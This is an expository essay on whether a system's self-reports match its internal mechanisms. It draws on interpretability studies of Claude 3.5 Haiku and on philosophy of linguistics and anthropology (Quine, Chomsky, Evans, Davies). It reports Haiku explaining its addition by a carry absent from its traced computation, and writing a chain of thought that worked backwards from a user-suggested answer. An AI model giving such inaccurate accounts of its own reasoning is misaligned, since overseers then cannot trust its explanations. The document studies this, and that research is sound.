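# Whether a system's self-reports match its internal mechanisms when its behaviour fits several explanations

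## Three accounts of what one system does

A self-report is a statement by a system about its own states, processes or reasons. People make such statements constantly, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large collections of text how to continue a given text piece by piece. A user who asks a language model how it arrived at an answer will usually get a fluent and sensible reply, but that reply may not match what happened inside the model. The answer alone seldom shows whether it does, because quite different procedures can give the same answers (philosophers call such rules extensionally equivalent). Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists encountered this problem in people long before anyone encountered it in machines. Machines offer an extra source of evidence, because researchers in a field called interpretability can open the system up and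 try to trace the computation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied, among other things, how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. Haiku is a small commercial model that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, released in October 2024. It gets 95 by a different method from the column addition taught in schools, in which one adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and then adds 1, 3 and 5.

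The network adds along two paths, neither of which contains anything that corresponds to carrying a one. The first path estimates the size of the sum. Parts that respond to numbers of about the right size feed a part that represents "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds another that represents a sum near 92. The second path handles only the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a stored entry for that pair, like a line in a memorised addition table, gives a sum that ends in 5. The network then combines the two results. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough total of 92 points to 95, which is three away, rather than 85, which is seven away.

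The researchers then asked Haiku for the sum in one word, got 95, and asked it to explain briefly how it had reached that answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. The team also traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same parts involved as when the sum was given alone, so the mismatch does not come from comparing an explanation of one calculation with the mechanism of another.

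The reply is partly right, since the 6 and the 9 do meet on the last-digit path. But it leaves out the rough-size path and includes a carry that does not appear in the traced computation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training. They say the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately, as the training algorithm adjusts the network until the sums come out right. This is plausible, since the school method must be common in the text, but it is an inference, because the trace runs back from the 95 and nobody traced the words of the explanation. Finding out how often such replies are wrong would also take systematic tests, not a single sum.

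### How the researchers traced the paths

Haiku is a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each element acts on the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every task. Its activations are the values the elements take while the network processes a particular text. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Attention layers move information between token positions, and other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons, transform the information at each position. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

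The network's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think performs a particular computation, in this case a group of features and the connections among them.

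To obtain the features, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, trained a second, more legible network to reproduce the output of Haiku's perceptron layers. Its largest version had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active at each token. They substituted this network for the perceptron layers and called the result a replacement model. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph whose points are the active features. The strength of an arrow between two points is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that links it to the second. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if that input passes a threshold.

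Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The team pruned them, typically keeping a tenth of the points and losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained, then grouped similar features by hand and named the groups. For addition, they could check the names unusually well by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature became active. A feature for rough size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as a regular grid.

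There is a mathematical reason for the memorised table. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, some from the first number and some from the second. A feature that responds whenever the total is 5 must respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its combined input from those two sums equals its combined input from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions occur in both pairs. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 each push the feature over its threshold, at least one of the other two sums must as well, so the feature also responds to a total of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore compute an exact sum directly from two separate numbers. An intermediate step has to register particular combinations, and the table entries do that. Ameisen and colleagues add that the constraint comes from an architecture shared by Haiku and the network they built to study it.

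All this describes the replacement model, which might reach the same outputs as Haiku by different means. The team therefore used interventions, deliberate changes to Haiku's own internal states, to see how the output changed. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku's answer became 98, which has the old tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the rough-size features instead left the last-digit path unaffected. Based on the first result, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92. It gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits.

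The 98 also does not rule out a carry, since 9 + 9 carries a one just as 6 + 9 does. The case against carrying rests more on how the paths connect in the traced graph. Column addition cannot finish the tens until it has added the ones, but in the graph the rough-size path uses the rough sizes of the two numbers, while the other path handles the last digits.

A better test of the labels came from outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found that the table entry for 6 and 9 also becomes active when Haiku completes certain academic references. One of them cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume dates from 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The researchers had based the label on sums, so correctly predicting an effect on a citation from it supports the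 label more strongly than another sum would have.

The method takes the attention patterns from the original network and holds them fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. The legible network's output for Haiku was also off by a normalised 21.7 per cent, and the graphs include the difference as error terms that nobody can interpret. Some of the agreement between graph and intervention is trivial, because the technique holds earlier layers at preset values and so guarantees the predicted effect there. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the final output. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. There is good evidence that Haiku uses these two paths, but much weaker evidence that it uses nothing else.

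### Before the answer and after it

Haiku answered 95 without any written working and explained its answer afterwards. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, which is working that the model writes out before it commits to an answer. A model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so a trace can help produce the answer. An explanation written after the answer cannot, but it might still draw on the computation behind the answer, because attention layers can fetch information from earlier positions.

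A trace can help produce an answer and still misdescribe how the system reached it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and mentioned that a person had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and that figure did lead to its answer. But the attribution graph shows that Haiku got 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested 4 and dividing by 5, which is not how the written working presented it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to fit.

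### Operational, representational and explanatory models

"How Haiku adds" can mean three things. The operational model is the organisation that actually produces a system's behaviour, whether or not the system can state it. For Haiku, this includes the two paths and everything the tracing missed. ("Model" is a slightly odd word here, since the operational model need not describe anything.) The representational model is the account of its own behaviour that the system has and can state. For Haiku, this is the school method, at least judging by one reply. Applying the term to a language model implies nothing about consciousness. The explanatory model is the account that an outside observer builds, here the attribution graph with its pruned arrows, hand-made groups and English labels.

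Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses about Haiku and say that there is almost always more to the mechanism than the stories they tell about it. This caution matters because a graph with hundreds of points is easy to mistake for the operational model, when it is only an explanatory one. Researchers check a self-report against their best explanatory model, not directly against the operational model, so a verdict that the self-report is false can be no more secure than the explanatory model is.

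The mechanism consists of the internal parts and causal steps that lead from input to output. It belongs to the operational side, while researchers' descriptions of it, even correct ones, belong to the explanatory side.

### Conscious and unconscious models in anthropology

Anthropologists had reason to make these distinctions decades before language models existed, because the people they study have their own theories about how their societies work. In *Structural Anthropology*, Lévi-Strauss (1963) distinguished conscious from unconscious models of social life. He credited the distinction to Franz Boas, a founder of American anthropology, who had pointed out that facts about a group are easier to analyse structurally when the group has not already interpreted them.

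Lévi-Strauss argued that, paradoxically, a more obvious social structure can be harder to discover, because people are more likely to have formed a model of it, and their model then obscures it. He thought such models were usually poor because they are norms, which serve to maintain a practice rather than explain it. His example was the Bororo of Brazil, whose villages follow a definite plan. He argued that the plan reflects the social organisation the Bororo consciously believe they have, and that this belief is illusory and even contradicts their actual organisation.

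He still did not dismiss what people say about themselves. He held that many of the societies anthropologists studied had better models of their own marriage rules than the anthropologists did. He also thought that a mistaken model deserves study, because the way it errs is one of the facts about the society, and possibly among the most significant. Similarly, Haiku's reply about carrying the one is rather good evidence of what people write when they explain addition, though it is poor evidence of how Haiku adds.

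The machine case is also a problem for Lévi-Strauss's claim that the best model is always the true one, by which he meant the simplest model that comes exclusively from the facts under consideration and accounts for all of them. If the facts are a long list of sums that Haiku got right, the school method is simple and accounts for all of them, but Haiku apparently doesn't use it. The simplest model that accounts for the facts is the true one only if the right facts are considered, and these may have to include facts about the inside of the system.

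The anthropologist Barbara Ward (1986) developed her interpretation of conscious models from her ethnography of the boat-people of Hong Kong. She asked how far the traditional pattern of the classical Chinese family had influenced what the fishing families of Kau Sai did. A representational model, which people hold of how their society works or ought to work, can shape their conduct and so be one of the causes of the behaviour it describes. The image of a screen hides this. A reasoning trace can likewise help cause an answer, whereas an explanation given afterwards can only influence what the system writes next.

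Ward took *Structural Anthropology* to distinguish the models a culture produces from the models observers produce, with "unconscious" as the name for the observers' models. The text supports that reading where it describes the anthropologist as building a model of phenomena whose systematic character the people have never noticed. But it also refers to an "unconscious reality" from which people's own ideas may be remote, and that reality existed before any anthropologist arrived. "Unconscious" therefore covers both the structure at work in a society and the observer's account of it. This does little harm as long as the observer is right. If the observer may be wrong, there must be three terms, one for the structure, one for the observer's account of it, and one for the people's own account.

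The three names used here come from the philosopher Peter Caws's article *Operational, Representational, and Explanatory Models*, published in *American Anthropologist* in 1974, which drew a rejoinder in 1976. Caws was writing for anthropologists. The wording of the definitions above and their extension to language models are this report's additions.

Some anthropologists have doubted that an observer can explain an activity independently of how its participants understand it. Ladislav Holý argues in *Knowledge and Behaviour* that human activities define themselves, so interpretation has to start from the categories of the people involved, and that outsiders' categories distort local systems of knowledge. This argument has considerable merit for activities that depend on what people take them to be, such as a wedding, which is a wedding partly because those present regard it as one. But Haiku's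 last-digit path would perform the same computation whether Haiku explained its answers by carrying or by something unrelated. Holý's argument therefore has little bearing on a system's mechanism, though it may have more on the system's reasons.

### When two accounts agree and the third does not

With three accounts in play, any two can agree while the third goes astray.

| The two that agree | The one that differs | Example |
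|---|---|---|
| Operational and explanatory | Representational | The traced graph has Haiku adding by rough size and last digit, and Haiku's reply describes carrying the one. |
| Operational and representational | Explanatory | A society's own model of its marriage rules fits its practice better than the anthropologists' model does, as Lévi-Strauss thought often happened. |
| Representational and explanatory | Operational | An observer who sees only Haiku's answers and its explanation concludes that it carries the one. |

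The observer in the last row is invented, but almost everyone who uses a language model is in the same position. To such an observer, the evidence for Haiku's explanation looks stronger than it is, because the answers are right, the method it describes would produce them, and it matches what the observer would have guessed. The guess and Haiku's reply may well both come from the way schools teach addition, in which case their agreement adds almost nothing to the support for either. The right answers add little more, because the two-path procedure also yields 95.

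## Different rules that produce the same behaviour

Correct answers to addition problems are consistent with both the school method and the two paths that researchers traced in Haiku. The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty about grammar. Native speakers keep to patterns that few of them can state, and linguists can describe those patterns with different sets of rules. Quine asked what could make one set the rules that speakers actually use.

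### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one based on Latin grammar and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that they were extensionally equivalent, meaning that both pick out the same infinite set of sentences as well formed, though he admitted that the real ones disagree at some points. In his example, boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

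A rule fits behaviour if it describes it accurately, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. Quine added that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit the speech of people who grew up with English, but neither guides it, apart from traces of what they learned at school.

A system's behaviour can fit a rule that the system does not know. Falling bodies, for example, fit the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations correctly describes her movements, but she does not need to know the equations to keep her balance.

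A rule guides someone's behaviour only if it affects the behaviour and the person can state it, and a system can meet one condition without the other. Haiku could state the rule about carrying the one, and its answers fit that rule, but the traced computation contained no carry. Similarly, a fluent Danish boy might still be able to recite Jespersen's rules years after they had stopped affecting what he said, and his recitation would then be poor evidence of guidance. Quine did not discuss this possibility, since he used the boys as the clear case of guidance.

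Quine found the reverse combination, a rule that has an effect although nobody can state it, in the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. According to Quine, earlier grammarians used trees to help them specify the right set of sentences, and each could draw them in his own way. Chomsky and his followers held that speakers have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so a grammar can produce all the right sentences and still be wrong because it assigns them the wrong trees.

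Quine accepted that speakers can produce endless new sentences, so they cannot have learned each one separately and must have some unconscious habit of building sentences in a treelike way. But he questioned the further claim that they unconsciously favour one system of rules over another that is just as unconscious and has the same output.

Quine thought the claim about speakers' minds could not be defended by saying that any equivalent grammar would be hopelessly complicated. If that is true, a grammarian can choose the simplest system that yields the right sentences, and the claim adds nothing to the grammarian's work. The claim has content only if some rivals are about equally manageable, and experience with alternative axiom systems in mathematics makes it easy to believe that some are.

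Quine therefore demanded evidence. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot provide it, because equivalent grammars allow exactly the same sentences. The evidence has to come from some other disposition, meaning a tendency to react in a certain way in certain circumstances. Quine suggested a readiness to make or accept certain transformations of sentences, or certain inferences, and not others, but he did not work out an example.

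Chomsky dismissed the notion of dispositions to speak, pointing out that the probability of his uttering any given English sentence was indistinguishable from that of his uttering a given Japanese one. Quine replied that the notion of solubility would be useless too if it left out being in water. He meant dispositions to react in a specific circumstance, such as a speaker's assent, dissent or bewilderment when someone puts a sentence to her.

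### Asking the speakers

Two grammars can allow exactly the same sentences but divide them differently. One might divide "Mary saw John" into "Mary saw" and "John", and the other into "Mary" and "saw John". Quine questioned the view that native speakers tacitly agree on one division and that the other is wrong.

Linguists could ask a speaker whether the real constituents are AB and C, but Quine objected that if she said yes, they would not know what she had agreed to. They need a test because they do not know what it means for AB to be a "real" constituent for someone who has never thought about constituents, and asking her only repeats the question they could not interpret. His objection does not depend on speakers lying or lacking insight.

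Even when many speakers agree, their agreement can have several explanations. Quine compared this with the work of the psychologist Smith Stevens, who spent years asking people whether one sound was twice as loud or half again as loud as another, or twice as high. Their answers showed a regular, though not linear, relation to the physical measurements. Quine found the regularity surprising and could not say what it was a regularity of. People might have similar experiences and mean the same thing by "half again as loud". They might all be making the same error about physical volume. Or their experiences might differ, and differences in how they use the words might compensate.

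Quine also described an experiment that avoided this circularity. Apostel and colleagues in Geneva studied analytic sentences, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried". They gave people several untitled lists, one of which contained only sentences the experimenters considered analytic, and asked them to sort further sentences into the lists. Quine called the outcome at best indecisive, but the design was sound because the task depended on the distinction without asking people about it or requiring them to understand the word "analytic".

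The circle is also limited to cases where investigators have no idea what would make the answer true apart from the answer itself. Carrying the one is a definite step that researchers can look for without consulting Haiku, so Haiku's reply to "Did you carry the one?" can be false. Quine's argument therefore shows that a self-report cannot supply the standard for its own correctness, but it does not show that self-reports are worthless in general.

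### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Chomsky replied that Quine had found nothing peculiar to language, since the evidence in any science fits more than one theory and physicists do not conclude from this that there is no truth about physics. Hornstein (1998) reports in the encyclopedia article *Noam Chomsky* that Chomsky took Quine to be making a much stronger claim about language, that "there is no real question of right choice" between rival accounts.

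Underdetermination means that the evidence fits more than one account, though one of them may be true. Indeterminacy is stronger, because it means that no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the accounts true. Whether a coin in a locked safe shows heads is underdetermined for anyone outside, but the coin does show one side or the other. The number of hairs Sherlock Holmes had is indeterminate, because Conan Doyle did not say and there is nothing else to consult. Peterson (online 2022) makes the same distinction in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* when he states the Quinean answer to critics who regard indeterminacy as ordinary underdetermination in linguistics.

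Quine's argument needs two premises. The first is that the rival grammars agree with all possible evidence about what speakers would say and accept, not just the evidence collected so far. The second is that only facts about what speakers would say and accept could make a grammar right. Without the second premise, two grammars could match every possible utterance and reaction, and one could still be right because it described how the speaker's brain builds sentences.

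Quine's 1970 paper establishes neither premise. He even allowed that further inquiry might convince him that speakers have one grammar implicitly in mind, if someone first clarified the criteria. He argued for indeterminacy mainly about translation, and his remarks about the Danish schoolboys support only a demand that linguists explain what would count as evidence.

Chomsky traced Quine's thesis about translation to a theory of learning. According to Hornstein, Chomsky read Quine as assuming that children start with little more than an inborn sense of similarity among simple physical stimuli, and learn the rest through conditioning, which links sentences to stimuli and to one another. Chomsky thought this implausible and said that Quine had given no evidence for it. Children hear a finite number of utterances, many of them slurred or broken off, and get little correction that they heed,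 yet they quickly master an unlimited language. Chomsky concluded that they must have a rich innate system, which would restrict the grammars they could acquire.

One way to choose between grammars with the same output is to prefer the one that a child could learn. Hornstein's account of the English passive is an example. An early version of Chomsky's grammar had a special rule that turned "John kicks the ball" into "the ball is kicked by John". Chomsky later replaced it with a general rule for moving noun phrases, which the passive uses twice. By itself, the general rule also allows nonsense such as "was jumped by John", so he added general conditions to block it.

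Suppose the old and new grammars yield the same sentences. The new one leaves the child less to learn, because its rule contains nothing specific to passives, but only if the conditions are innate and do not have to be learned too. The argument for the new grammar is therefore no stronger than the separate case for innateness. It is ordinary scientific inference, as Chomsky said, though it takes a fairly long chain of reasoning.

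Psychologists have also tested for phrase boundaries more directly, and found that people who hear a click during a sentence tend to perceive it as closer to a boundary than it was. This looks like what Quine asked for, a way to test whether AB is a constituent without mentioning constituents. Chomsky (1992) called the finding, for the time being, "more of a discovery about the validity of the experiment". Linguists already had other evidence about phrase boundaries, and the clicks agreed with it. Scientists do calibrate instruments in this way. But if the other evidence consists of judgements about which sentences are well formed, it cannot favour one of two grammars that generate the same sentences, so the clicks may be more useful than Chomsky allowed.

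Chomsky also objected to the idea that people follow a rule only if they are conscious of it. In an example that Hornstein reports, Chomsky imagines a theory that perfectly describes everything the language faculty contributes between sound waves reaching the ear and comprehension, and asks what more anyone could want. This is a good objection to Quine's stipulation that a rule guides only those who can state it, but not to his demand for criteria, since somebody would still have to show that the theory was true of speakers and that an equivalent one was not.

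*Quine and Chomsky* (King, 2019) argues that Chomsky did not answer Quine adequately, contrary to what King describes as the general consensus. King prefers the approach of the philosopher Michael Devitt, who separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules speakers use to process them. On that approach, a grammar can describe sentences correctly even if no speaker uses it to process them. Chomsky seems to be right that nothing so far forces us to infer indeterminacy from underdetermination. But Quine still has a point, because the claim that the rules are somewhere inside the speaker is not yet testable.

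### Burling and the analysis of kinship terms

Anthropologists had run into much the same problem a few years earlier. In componential analysis, an anthropologist looks for distinctions, called components, that separate each word in a related set from all the others. The encyclopedia article *Componential Analysis* dates the method's first ethnographic use to Ward Goodenough's 1951 work on kinship in Truk, Micronesia.

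An analyst can divide the English words "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" first by generation and then by sex, or first by sex and then by generation. Both orders give every relative the right word. If each step divides a group in two until every word stands alone, there are 15 ways to divide four words, 945 for six, and more than 34 million for ten. Many of these would seem bizarre to any speaker, but the logic of the method gives no reason to reject them.

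Burling (1964), in *Cognition and Componential Analysis*, wrote that some anthropologists had noticed alternative analyses, but that none, to his knowledge, had considered how many were logically possible or what that number implied. In his subtitle, he asked whether analysts were discovering something that really existed in the language ("God's truth") or merely working out rules that gave the right results ("hocus-pocus").

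Burling's own examples included names of trees and diseases, according to a student summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1964* reports. An analyst who sorts trees into needled and leafy ones will have trouble with a cedar, because it is not really either. Burling also took up Charles Frake's classification of disease terms among the Subanun of Mindanao, in the Philippines. He said he would go on suspecting that hundreds of analyses were possible until Frake analysed the whole system and explained how he had chosen his version. Burling leaned heavily towards the hocus-pocus view, and recommended that anthropologists show how people apply terms to things in the world and give up the search for cognitive structures.

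Appell (1980), in *Epistemological Issues in Anthropological Inquiry*, recalls that practitioners had claimed to represent the "real" cognitive world of a society's members, and says that after Burling's argument they needed additional methods to support this claim. Anthony Wallace and Goodenough added that if several analyses work equally well, members of one society might not share a single system. Quine later asked whether the unconscious rules of grammar are even the same from one native speaker to the next.

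Appell describes two tests that the anthropologist Paul Kay proposed. The analyst predicts which actions people will judge appropriate or, in the test Kay considered stronger, what people will do. Kay's example was a rule that a couple should live with the husband's matri-sib, a group related through mothers, if the group has its own territory and owns uncultivated land. Anyone who knows the rule and the relevant facts about a couple can predict where they will live.

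These tests can expose a wrong rule or separate rules that happened to agree on the cases observed so far, but they cannot separate rules that agree on every case. For example, a couple who ask about territory and then land will end up in the same house as a couple who ask in the reverse order.

Another check is to compare the analysis with what speakers say. *Hocus Pocus and Extensionism in Central Malaya* (1970) compared rival definitions of Semai kinship terms with the Semai's own rules for using them properly, and found several inconsistencies. The comparison favoured a modified componential analysis that allowed terms to have both primary and derived meanings. This check largely avoids Quine's circle, because people understand a question about whom to call "uncle" much better than a question about constituents. But it compares the anthropologist's explanatory model with the speakers'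 representational model, and the operational model may differ from both.

### A language of 100 sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), the British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test that does not rely on what speakers can say. His subject was theories of meaning, which use a set of basic statements, or axioms, to derive the conditions under which each sentence of a language is true. In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986), Wright sets out Evans's example and then criticises it at length.

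The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If a names John and F means "is bald", then Fa is true if and only if John is bald. One theory of this language, T1, has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, and treats the sentences as unrelated. A second theory, T2, has 21 axioms. Ten specify what the names refer to, and ten specify what an object must be like to satisfy each predicate. The last states that a sentence is true if and only if the object named satisfies the predicate.

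For each of the 100 sentences, T1 and T2 give the same meaning. Evans asked what it would take for a speaker to tacitly know one theory and not the other.

Evans did not think that such a speaker would believe the axioms. If I believe that a food is poisonous, I can avoid it, keep it from my family or give it to an enemy, depending on what else I believe and want. A rat that has been ill from a food only avoids it, and Evans saw no point in saying that the rat has a belief. He thought that a speaker's grasp of an axiom is more like the rat's state than like my belief, because it only produces an understanding of sentences and does not combine with the speaker's other beliefs to yield new ones.

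Evans therefore described tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows that the name a refers to John if and only if she has the following disposition. For any predicate φ and condition ψ, if she tacitly knows that an object satisfies φ just when it is ψ, and she hears a sentence that combines φ with a, she will judge that the sentence is true just when John is ψ. The definition for a predicate works the same way, with the name as the part that varies.

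This does not yet favour T2, because a speaker who had memorised a list would make all the same judgements. Evans answered that a disposition, in the full-blooded sense he intended, is an underlying state that causes the judgements. The speaker has 100 such states if T1 describes her, one for each sentence, but only 20 if T2 does, one for each word. Under T2, two states help to cause her reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to cause her reactions to ten sentences.

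Evans turned the question of which rules a speaker has "in mind" into a question about her operational model. This gives a definite meaning to Chomsky's midpoint between fitting and guiding. A set of rules can be the speaker's own, even though she cannot state them, if the causes of her behaviour divide up as the rules do.

### Learning, loss and revision

Different causes lead to different patterns in how abilities are gained and lost. Ten well-chosen sentences can contain all 20 words. A learner who masters those ten in the way T2 describes, and who can tell the names from the predicates, should then understand the other 90 without further teaching, whereas a learner who fits T1 should understand only the ten.

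Loss works the same way. If the T2 speaker forgets what a refers to, she loses all ten sentences that contain it and keeps the rest. The T1 speaker can lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. She could also lose exactly those ten, but if ten of her 100 entries failed at random, the chance that they would all share a word is about one in 866 billion.

Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's nervous system would settle the question, and that learning and loss provided good evidence in the meantime. Wright thought Evans had the order backwards, because facts about learning and loss would determine which account of the nervous system we should accept. In a neural network, researchers can cause losses deliberately, as they did with Haiku's last-digit features.

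Wright noticed that T2 has 21 axioms, but Evans counts only 20 states in the speaker. No state corresponds to the axiom about how names and predicates combine, because Evans's definitions already build its effect into the states for the words. Yet without that axiom, T2 would not yield the meaning of any sentence.

The oddity matters because another theory has exactly 20 axioms. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, calls it T3. T3 keeps the ten axioms for names and moves the principle of combination into each of the ten axioms for predicates. Under its axiom for F, a sentence combining any name with F is true if and only if the thing named is bald. T3 makes the same predictions as T2 about how a speaker learns new sentences and what the speaker loses after forgetting a word.

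Martin Davies discussed the difference between T2 and T3 in a 1987 paper whose title asks whether a difference of 5 per cent can matter. (Twenty-one is 5 per cent more than 20.) He answered by considering how speakers revise their competence as well as how they lose it. Suppose that combining a name with a predicate came to deny what it used to affirm, so that Fa now meant that John was not bald, and a speaker discovered this from sentences containing F and G. If her competence has the structure of T2, she can change one shared element and will then understand sentences with H in the new way too. If it has the structure of T3, there is no shared element to change, so she has to revise H separately.

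| What happens | T1 (100 axioms) | T2 (21 axioms) | T3 (20 axioms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker hears a new combination of known words | She does not understand it | She understands it | She understands it |
| One axiom for a name or a sentence drops out | She loses one sentence | She loses ten sentences | She loses ten sentences |
| A predicate changes its meaning | She makes ten revisions | She makes one revision | She makes one revision |
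| Combining a name and a predicate changes its meaning | She makes 100 revisions | She makes one revision | She makes ten revisions |

Davies also brought in revision because patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores the 100 sentences separately, as in T1, in memory cells laid out in a ten-by-ten grid. The cells depend on two kinds of nutrient, and the supply follows the layout of the grid. When part of the supply fails, the speaker loses a whole row or column of cells, and with it exactly the sentences that share a name or a predicate. Her losses look like those of a T2 speaker, even though she stores each sentence separately.

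The calculation about random failure does not help here, because the failures are not random. Revision does distinguish her from a speaker who has a state that embodies the meaning of F. If F comes to mean "is tall" and she corrects the entry for Fa, the nutrients do not correct the other nine entries that contain F. Davies attributed this to a causal structure that was not sensitive to the information stored in the cells. A state that embodies the meaning of F has to do more than preserve or lose all ten sentences together. It also has to change how the speaker understands all ten when the information changes.

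Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available. It answers Quine's demand by giving a reason to prefer one of several equivalent sets of rules, and it doesn't require asking speakers which set they use.

### What the patterns leave open

The tests work only if the speaker does not reason out the answers. Someone who had memorised a list of 100 sentences might notice that those with F all concern baldness, and could then work out what a new one means and pass the learning test. Once she had spotted the change, she could also revise all her entries one by one. Evans defined tacit knowledge to exclude such reasoning, but to rule it out, an observer who sees only the results would need evidence about speed or about what the speaker was attending to.

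*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* suggests that someone might invent a story like the nutrient case about revision. Suppose that the grid came with a mechanism that rewrote the rest of a row whenever one entry changed. The speaker would still have 100 separate entries, but would revise them as T2 predicts. A defender of Davies could reply that the mechanism and the entries together are a shared state for the word. That may be right, but the reply needs an account of when a mechanism carries information and when it merely has the right effects, and the post argues that Davies had not supplied a full one.

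Wright raised a different objection. Suppose patterns of learning and loss show that a single state underlies all ten sentences containing a. One could keep T1 as the theory of meaning and add that these ten entries have a common cause in the nervous system. This would fit the evidence as well as T2 does, and the added remark would not mention meaning. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Miller (1997) defended what he called the mirror constraint, which requires a theory of meaning to reflect the causal structure of the speaker's competence. The blog attributes to him the reply that any theory that satisfies this constraint and yields the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever vocabulary it uses. This reply settles what to call the theory but does not identify anything further in the speaker that makes her states concern John and baldness.

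The criterion also assumes that each axiom has its own physical state. Wright doubted that this must be so. He compared the theorist of meaning to someone who tries to explain how pigeons find their way home by writing a program that would do it, then asks how the bird embodies the program. He saw no reason to expect one physical state for each item in the program. If several items share a state, damage to it will produce a mixture of losses that corresponds to no single axiom. This problem could arise in practice, since most neurons in Haiku respond to several unrelated things.

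Even where the match is close, some differences go undetected. One speaker might retrieve the name's meaning before the predicate's, and another after it. Both would learn, lose and revise the same sentences, because the criterion depends on which abilities share a cause, not on the order in which the causes act. The two couples who choose a house differ in the same way. Timing the steps or examining the mechanisms directly might distinguish them, but Evans's and Davies's patterns would not.

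The patterns also don't show how speakers would explain their own ability. Two people could both have the structure of T2, and so pass and fail the same tests, even if one had studied semantics and could recite the 21 axioms while the other sincerely believed that she had learned every sentence by heart. The blog post concludes that "tacit knowledge" is a misleading name for what they have in common, because a speaker can have it without grasping the theory's concepts or being able to offer any part of the theory as a reason.

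## Whether looking inside picks out one mechanism

Evans asked whether the causes of a speaker's judgements are divided in the same way as the rules, but nobody could look inside the speaker to check. Researchers who study an artificial network can read every weight, record every activation and change any of them. In a few cases, this access has largely settled which of several equivalent rules the network uses. But several algorithms can pass the usual test of whether a network carries out an algorithm, even for the same network, and almost any algorithm passes if the test has no restrictions.

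### Swapping internal states

The test comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer in *Causal Abstraction* as a common language for many interpretability methods, including circuit analysis. A claim of this kind consists of a high-level algorithm and a mapping. The algorithm is a short series of steps with named intermediate variables. The mapping assigns each variable to some of the network's internal states and specifies which states stand for which values.

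To test the claim, researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace the states assigned to a variable with the states that another input, the source, produces. They make the same change in the algorithm, taking that variable's value from the source and everything else from the base. Write x for the base, x′ for the source, h for the internal states and V for the variable. The claim then requires that, for every pair of inputs,

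network(x, with h set to h(x′)) = algorithm(x, with V set to V(x′)).

The proportion of swaps on which the two sides agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A left-first algorithm adds a and b, then adds c. A right-first algorithm adds b and c, then adds a. The network has two internal states. The first holds twice the sum of a and b, the second holds c, and the output is the second state plus half the first. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the states are 6 and 3, and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 0, 7), they are 8 and 7, and the output is 11.

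Left-first has one intermediate variable, a + b, which maps to the first state. Its value for the source is 4, so after the swap the algorithm gives 4 + 3 = 7. Replacing 6 with 8 in the network gives 8/2 + 3, which is also 7. Right-first has the variable b + c, whose value for the source is 7, so it predicts 1 + 7 = 8, but swapping the network's first state gives 7, swapping the second gives 10, and swapping both gives 11. No other mapping would make right-first fit, because the bases (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) put the network into identical states, yet right-first predicts 8 after the swap for the first and 9 for the second. Looking inside therefore rules out right-first, even though the two algorithms always give the same sums.

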